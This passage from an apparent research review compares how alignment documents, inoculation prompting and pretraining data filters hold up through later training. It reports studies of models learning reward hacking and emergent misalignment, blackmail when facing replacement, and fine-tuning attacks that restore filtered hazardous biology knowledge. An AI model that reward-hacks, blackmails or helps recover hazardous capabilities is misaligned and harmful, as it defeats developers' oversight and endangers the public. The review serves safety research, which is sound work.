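In the hardest case, reinforcement learning rewards behavior that the documents were supposed to make harmless. Reward hacking, or cheating on training tasks, can cause emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. They trained it on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass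 by cheating.

Before reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debates and approved of cheating in its own answers. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models.

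This seems to conflict with the work described in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, where documents did break the link between cheating and broader misalignment. The details of the training may explain the difference. Jose and Stastny found that documents could create a new association, for example between reward hacking and particular ethical views, which then appeared after reinforcement learning. They suggest that overriding an association the model already has is harder. If so, documents might work better if placed earlier, before the model forms the unwanted association, but none of these studies has tested this.

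Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found something similar with a broader intervention. They trained an existing assistant using documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning based on a constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The model still learned the rewarded behaviour, but the earlier training slowed the change and preserved some good behaviour on other tests.

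### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also change the fine-tuning data instead of preparing the model beforehand. One way is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to coding and other tasks. For example, if some training answers pass the tests by hard-coding the results, the prompt includes an instruction to hard-code them. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The instruction is absent when people use the model.

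A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives an example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with a prompt describing it as always speaking Spanish learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the prompt is removed. In the same paper, a prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings.

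*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested whether the two methods interfere with each other, using two 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on curated, alignment-oriented data and one pretrained on unfiltered data. In all three, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% without inoculation to 0.2–0.3%.

The pretraining data therefore did not noticeably change how well the prompts worked. The formal test established only that the prompt's effect was the same to within 3 percentage points, a wide margin for an effect of 6 to 7 points, but the final rates were almost identical. The models also had similar rates without inoculation, which agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that aligned documents gave no reliable protection after harmful fine-tuning. For this problem, changing the fine-tuning prompts had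 a much larger effect than changing the pretraining data.

Low misalignment rates after inoculation can be misleading, though. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The model still showed misalignment under some harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be direct and honest.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) moved the inoculation into midtraining in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the follow-up Young described. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on 300 million tokens of documents about a special mode, mixed with as much ordinary pretraining text. The documents explain that AIs may misbehave in this mode for research purposes but remain aligned outside it. They then trained the model on 258 million tokens of ordinary chat data that never mentioned the mode,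 and finally fine-tuned it on harmful advice with a prompt that placed it in the mode.

Outside the mode, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. Its average rate on broader tests of misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. So the association survived ordinary chat training and still affected what the model learned afterwards. However, ordinary inoculation prompting, which requires no midtraining, reduced harmful advice further and worked about as well on the broader tests.

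The results also depended on the number of documents and the model. The method had little effect with 10 million tokens of documents and worked best with 300 million. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose again, to 38% for harmful advice and 26% on the broader tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, with so many documents, the descriptions of bad behaviour may affect the model more than the condition attached to them. The method didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and results were mixed at 550 billion. Telling the 120-billion-parameter model that it was in "quarantine mode" also raised harmful advice from 21% to 51%, even without the special token.

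### Why do the results disagree?

The table compares the main experiments with documents.

| Study | Model | Position of the documents | Document tokens | Later training | Test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | After midtraining | 500 million | SFT and DPO | Written choices | 15% misaligned, against 35% without documents |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | After pretraining | 340 million | SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning | Written choices, chat, agentic tasks | A gap on written choices, little consistent difference on chat, none on average on agentic tasks |
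| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Qwen, 32 billion | Before alignment fine-tuning | 41 million in the test of scale | SFT on aligned conversations | Email agent facing replacement | 5–7% misaligned, against 14–48% with reasoning examples alone |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Haiku-class | Before SFT | Up to about 350 million across experiments | SFT and reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail and related scenarios | Advantage persisted |
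| Baines and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | After pretraining | 190 million | SFT with 2% conflicting examples | Charter or profit | 13% followed the charter, against 90% without conflicting examples |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Nemotron, 120 billion | Before post-training | 300 million | Chat training, then harmful advice | Broad misalignment | 17%, against 41% without documents |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama, 70 billion | After post-training | 200 million | Reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating | Broad misalignment | No protection |

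Neither model size nor dose separates the successes from the failures. Documents helped in models from 6.9 to 120 billion parameters, and 41 million tokens did more for the Qwen models than 340 million did for OpenAI's. A larger dose might still have helped OpenAI's, since the right amount probably depends on the model and the documents.

**Differences in later training fit the pattern of results best.** Late placement worked most clearly when later training supported the documents, as the alignment examples for Qwen and Anthropic's harmlessness training did, or at least didn't oppose them. The effect was weaker when later training had a different goal, and late placement mostly failed when that training rewarded the opposite behavior. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with poisoned data, where the only attack to fail was the jailbreak, which post-training opposed.

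The choice of test also explains part of the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. On blackmail, the one kind of test they clearly share, both found that models trained on aligned documents behaved substantially better than models trained without them. OpenAI's negative conclusion is based mainly on averages over other tests, most of which Anthropic didn't report. But OpenAI's misaligned documents also reduced blackmail, so whether the documents were aligned or misaligned may have mattered less on that test than what they were about.

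It is harder to judge whether the type of document matters. OpenAI used stories and articles about single decisions, while the Anthropic studies used text explaining a whole set of principles. Explained values worked better than bare rules in the Qwen models, which suggests that the type does matter. However, nobody has put both kinds of document through the same reasoning-focused post-training, and the charter documents also contained principles, yet their effect didn't last after 164 bad examples.

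All the main experiments added their documents after ordinary pretraining, so they show that late placement can work, but not that it works better than early placement. When it fails, they can't show whether the effects of the same documents would have lasted longer if the model had seen them during pretraining.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic has described the clearest use of such documents in production. Kutasov and colleagues write that the company aligns Claude with constitution documents, high-quality example conversations and diverse reinforcement-learning environments, and that it has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The preface to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says more generally that the constitution plays a crucial role in training.

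These models behave better than Claude 4 on Anthropic's tests, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the documents, because the company improved other parts of its safety training at the same time. Some of the conversations were effective by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of chats in which it advises people facing ethical dilemmas. Its average misalignment rate over three scenarios fell from 22% to about 1%, even though the chats did not resemble the test. This is close to the more demanding baseline that Tice and colleagues did not include, and it suggests that good post-training data can achieve much of what developers hope to get from documents.

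Anthropic still found documents better than chats for teaching models the contents of the constitution. Models trained on the same documents converted into questions and answers recalled less and made up more. Anthropic suggests this is because models normally learn facts from pretraining-style text, while chat data mainly teaches them how an assistant behaves.

OpenAI's post doesn't say whether the company uses alignment documents in its released models. The company's researchers chose midtraining because changes there are easier to try safely than changes to pretraining, and developers are therefore more likely to adopt them.

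## Which phases must a filter for hazardous knowledge cover?

The simplest way to keep a model from learning hazardous content is to filter it out before training. A developer might need to filter only the last phases of pretraining if knowledge learned earlier fades for good, but has to filter every phase if an attacker can recover that knowledge by fine-tuning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, the same amounts that Tice and colleagues used, and tried to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology. The answers are fairly harmless but are a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish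 in a test.

### How the filter works

The filter has a cheap first step and an optional second one.

1. A language model goes through 15,231 papers on the target subjects and lists scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. It then checks whether each term really relates to biological risk.
2. The researchers keep a term only if papers on the target subjects account for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers. This leaves a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
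3. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the data, which settles the matter for about 91% of documents.
4. The strict version of the filter deletes all the others. In the looser version, a small classifier scores each of them in chunks, and the filter deletes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The strict filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The looser filter removed 4.96% of midtraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with other text, some of it repeated, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

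The filter was set to remove too much rather than too little. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier also wrongly removed some midtraining documents, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

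### Strict in one phase, looser in the other

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model for each combination of strict and looser filtering in the two phases. The table shows each model's scores on two biology tests. The first test shows the model four options per question. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question text, leaving 868. The second test doesn't show the options together, and counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on both.

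| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of the two | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

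Without filtering, the average biology score was 14.7 points above chance. With filtering, it was 5 to 6 points above chance for every combination of pretraining and midtraining filters tested. Loosening the midtraining filter raised the average by 0.5 points when the pretraining filter was strict and lowered it by 0.5 points when the pretraining filter was looser. Loosening the pretraining filter raised the average by 1.1 points when the midtraining filter was strict and by 0.1 points when it was looser.

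These differences are too small to interpret, because the sampling error on 868 questions is about 1.6 points and there was only one model for each combination. The differences on the general tests aren't much more informative. Most of the spread comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores seem to be unstable, since a short round of training on multiple-choice questions raised them by 8 to 10 points in a separate experiment.

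That round of training is also a small test of whether the effect of filtering lasts. It used about 36 million tokens of questions that the researchers had screened with the blocklist. The biology score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% for the unfiltered model, and from 33.9% to 35.8% for the model with strict filtering in pretraining and looser filtering in midtraining. The gap stayed at about 10 points, so the filtered model's low score doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the question format.

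Strict filtering in the first phase therefore still works when the last phase is filtered less strictly, and the reverse also seems to hold. However, even the looser filter is fairly strict. It removes more than half as many midtraining documents as the strict one, and the extra documents it lets through are ones the classifier labeled harmless. Every combination filters both phases. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model with a much weaker filter, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents, but they left it out of this comparison.

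### Resistance to tampering

To find out whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the papers behind WMDP-Bio, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted substantially at the end. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on safeguards added after training.

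The main safeguard of that kind was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

These tests covered one model with the strict filter throughout and one with a looser filter. In the main text, O'Brien and colleagues describe the second model's filter as strict in pretraining and looser in midtraining, but their list of released models suggests that it was looser in both phases. They report no tampering results for a model with the looser filter in pretraining and the strict filter in midtraining.

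The attack resembles an unfiltered last phase in some ways, because it trains the model on hundreds of millions of tokens of hazardous biology after clean pretraining and midtraining. It doesn't show that midtraining needs no filter. If the documents that the looser filter removed were of average length, they contained about 2.5 billion tokens, eight times as many as the attack used. Midtraining also had a peak learning rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the rate in the attack. The attack made many more updates per token because it used far smaller batches, but unfiltered midtraining could still teach the model much more.

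O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run more. They think the shortage of good data may be the bigger obstacle for attackers. The WMDP questions and papers cost their creators over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the filtered models may have been slow to recover for reasons besides the removed information.

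Filtering can't protect against information that a user supplies in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on difficult biology questions. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried an alternative to removing more text. Along with the strict filter, they added biology papers with deliberate errors to the midtraining data, hoping that false knowledge would make the true facts harder to learn. The model learned slightly more slowly during some attacks, but on most tests the false papers didn't help, and they often raised the biology scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model better at guessing answers to biology questions.

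### What would filtering only the last phase save?

Midtraining is a tenth the size of pretraining in these experiments, so a developer might hope to filter only the midtraining data. The table compares using the looser filter on midtraining alone with using it on both phases.

| | Midtraining only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens screened | 50 billion | 550 billion |
| Documents screened | 89 million | 499 million |
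| Computing operations to run the classifier | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| The same, with the cost of building the filter | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total as a share of training compute | 0.61% | 0.83% |
| Fall in the average biology score | Not measured | 9.2 points |

Screening only the midtraining data takes a tenth as much classifier work as screening every phase, but it still uses almost three quarters as much compute overall, because the developer has to build the filter either way. The saving is only about 0.2% of the training compute.

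The saving is larger when measured in GPU time. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so filtering added 18%, far more than it added in operations. If GPU time divides between the phases in the same way as operations, not filtering the pretraining data would save about 2,600 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,500 at the price Tice and colleagues paid.

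A developer who wants to avoid running the classifier on pretraining data can filter that data with the blocklist alone, which needs only a text search on ordinary processors, and use the classifier only in midtraining. The disadvantage is lost data, since the strict filter deleted about 35 million pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues found that midtraining contained 19% of all documents flagged by the strict filter and 32% of those flagged by the weakest filter, whose flags are more likely to be correct. Filtering midtraining alone would therefore leave 68% to 81% of the flagged documents in the training data. The study didn't measure how much protection this would give.

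Some of that knowledge would fade during 50 billion tokens of clean midtraining. But the facts in these documents probably recur across many papers and web pages, which slows forgetting. An attacker could also restore part of what had faded. Filtering only midtraining would probably lower the score by much less than 9 points and protect even less against tampering.

Filtering the midtraining data might work better in these models than in most, because O'Brien and colleagues designed their midtraining mix to produce a high WMDP-Bio score in the unfiltered model. Academic papers made up 23% of the tokens. A filter would have less to remove from a mix that is mainly code and mathematics. A model like Olmo 3 also goes through a long-context extension after midtraining, and a filter would have to cover the long documents in that phase too.

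A direct test of which phases need filtering wouldn't require a new pretraining run, because O'Brien and colleagues released checkpoints from the end of both filtered and unfiltered pretraining. The unfiltered checkpoint could be midtrained on filtered data, and a filtered one on unfiltered data. Each run would take about 1,400 GPU-hours.

### The case for leaving some harmful text in

Filtering can also weaken useful abilities. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained without toxic text wrote less of it but were worse at recognising it. A model that can't recognise insults may be harder to train not to produce them.

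In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the clean text constant at about 20 billion tokens and varied the 4chan share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models with different random seeds for each mix.

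They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds directions in the model's activations that distinguish toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations away from toxicity as the model writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

| Method | No toxic text in pretraining | 10% toxic text in pretraining |
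|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt that asks for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen toxic text was more toxic than the clean model, but under every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Strong steering damages general ability, especially in the model that had seen toxic text, so the fairest comparison is between weak steering in that model and strong steering in the clean one. In that comparison, the model that had seen toxic text had a lower toxicity score (16.3 against 19.8) and predicted ordinary text better (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88).

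More toxic text wasn't always better. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic text and then rose, while DPO worked best at about 15%. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with toxic text and 46% against the model trained without it, but the test used 200 prompts, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

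To explain the result, Li and colleagues use the idea of entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of the directions that stand for concepts overlap. If *v* is the direction for a concept, scaled to length 1, the entanglement of concept *i* is its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|.

In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the representation of a rare kind of sequence was highly entangled with those of other kinds, and became less so as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, suppressing it in a model that has seen little toxic text would also disturb unrelated concepts. A result from the larger models fits this account. Classifiers trained on their activations detected toxicity about 1 percentage point better on average when 25% of the pretraining data came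 from 4chan.

The experiment didn't vary when the toxic text appeared. If a model mainly needs enough examples to form a clear concept, a developer might be able to supply them in midtraining. But if the concept has to form before other concepts take up the available directions, the examples would have to come early.

### Does this carry over to hazardous knowledge?

The benefit depends on steering that the developer applies later. Someone who downloads the weights can leave it out, and then has the model that scored 49.5 instead of 41.4. That may be an acceptable risk for toxicity, because people can write insults without a model's help. For instructions on growing a virus, the risk is that an attacker gets the unsteered model.

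O'Brien and colleagues propose that harmful text can help control a model's dispositions but not its precise knowledge. Almost any model can try to comply with a request, since that takes only ordinary language. But the mutations that a particular virus needs to spread through the air appear in very few documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily work them out.

To test the first half of this, they attacked the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, where training on safe text alone had given no protection. The model trained on filtered data was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to jailbreak with a series of examples in the prompt. Filtering had given large and lasting protection against biological knowledge but almost none against harmful compliance. The two sets of models differ in size and training,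 so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result fits the proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

A model may still learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject after that subject has been filtered out of its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute. They filtered medical text from the pretraining data of 1.8-billion-parameter models, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with the most thorough filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused other questions.

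Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is much easier than telling toxic from harmless uses of familiar words. As this explanation would predict, the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily permit one and refuse the other. Filtering whole documents also worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

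So the finding about toxic text is a reason to use different rules for different material, but little reason to leave hazardous biology in the data. For example, a developer could remove the biology from every phase while keeping some text that shows harmful requests and good responses to them.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a compromise for developers who need a model to keep hazardous knowledge. During continued pretraining, they put a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it isn't. Legitimate researchers can still use the knowledge, but so can anyone else who has the weights and knows the marker.

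Filtering pretraining data may not be enough to control dispositions, even if all later data are clean. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on filtered pictures and then fine-tuned them only on safe ones. Every model produced unsafe images more often afterwards, by 9.4 percentage points in one case. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such change in biological knowledge after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Image generators are very different from language models, and a model could plausibly recombine harmless visual features into an unsafe picture more easily than harmless sentences into a virology protocol.

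### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, because hazardous knowledge can appear in a few sentences of an otherwise useful document. A classifier labels each token as medical or not. The milder of their two methods keeps the medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stronger one replaces them with a placeholder, which removes them from the context too.

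They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared each with ordinary models of various sizes. After the stronger kind of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods were more effective in larger models. Token filtering also did less damage than document filtering to the models' knowledge of biology, which the researchers wanted to keep.

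Document filtering appears to have a smaller advantage against tampering in Rathi and Radford's results than in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford measured how many medical tokens an attacker needed to bring each 1.8-billion-parameter model up to the level of the unfiltered one. The attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after the stronger token filtering as after unlearning, a post-training treatment meant to remove knowledge, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The two studies differed in subject, model size and post-training treatment, so either figure could be misleading for a large model.

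Rathi and Radford filtered all of pretraining and had no separate midtraining phase, but their method of removing only the hazardous passages from a document may be most useful in midtraining. Most of the midtraining documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed came from a collection of academic papers, which are scarce and valuable as training text. A developer could delete whole documents from pretraining, where other web pages can replace them, and remove only the hazardous passages from midtraining documents. Neither study tried this combination.

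A token filter still makes mistakes, and a capable model might learn a lot from a few missed passages. Rathi and Radford found that, with enough pretraining compute, even a poor classifier can work well if the developer lowers its threshold and accepts losing more harmless text.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach is to train on the hazardous text but control where in the model the knowledge goes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets aside some weights for a hazardous subject at the start of pretraining. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, the method blocks updates to the other weights. At the end, the developer erases the reserved weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this can produce two models from one training run, one with the hazardous capability for trusted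 users and one without it for everybody else.

The method also tolerates missed documents better than a filter does. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, unlabeled hazardous text still mainly updated the reserved weights, apparently because the model already processed that subject there. This matters most in pretraining, where there are too many documents to check the labels by hand. But the developer has to reserve these weights from the start of training, since knowledge that has already spread through the model is much harder to isolate.

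*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to isolate it anyway, in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The method adds removable experts and freezes the weights that all tokens share. It then trains the rest according to a simple rule:

- hazardous text updates the removable experts and the router;
- ordinary text updates the original experts and the router.

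The original experts are not trained on hazardous text during this stage, so the hazardous knowledge they already contain should decay. The method therefore depends on a kind of forgetting that may be reversible. The frozen weights were also trained on hazardous text earlier, so an attacker might recover more from such a model than from one in which the knowledge was kept separate throughout training.

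*DETER* (2026) periodically interrupts pretraining and uses the hazardous documents in updates that suppress the hazardous subject, without setting any weights aside. These updates are meant to make the subject harder to learn later than it would be for a model that had never seen it. The study also compares this with suppression after pretraining, so it tests the timing of the treatment rather than the timing of the documents.

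### What developers say about filtering

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed companies' statements about this filtering and found no precise details of what each company had removed, how, how much, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a filter covered midtraining.

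The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering a language model's pretraining data while it was being prepared. The developers removed sensitive personal information from all of the data. They also removed duplicates and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content. They say that future filters will target specific harms, which suggests that the current ones are fairly general.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to the study of protein models, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The study also cites work in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2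 would have done, so it is unclear how much of the filter's protection the fine-tuning removed.
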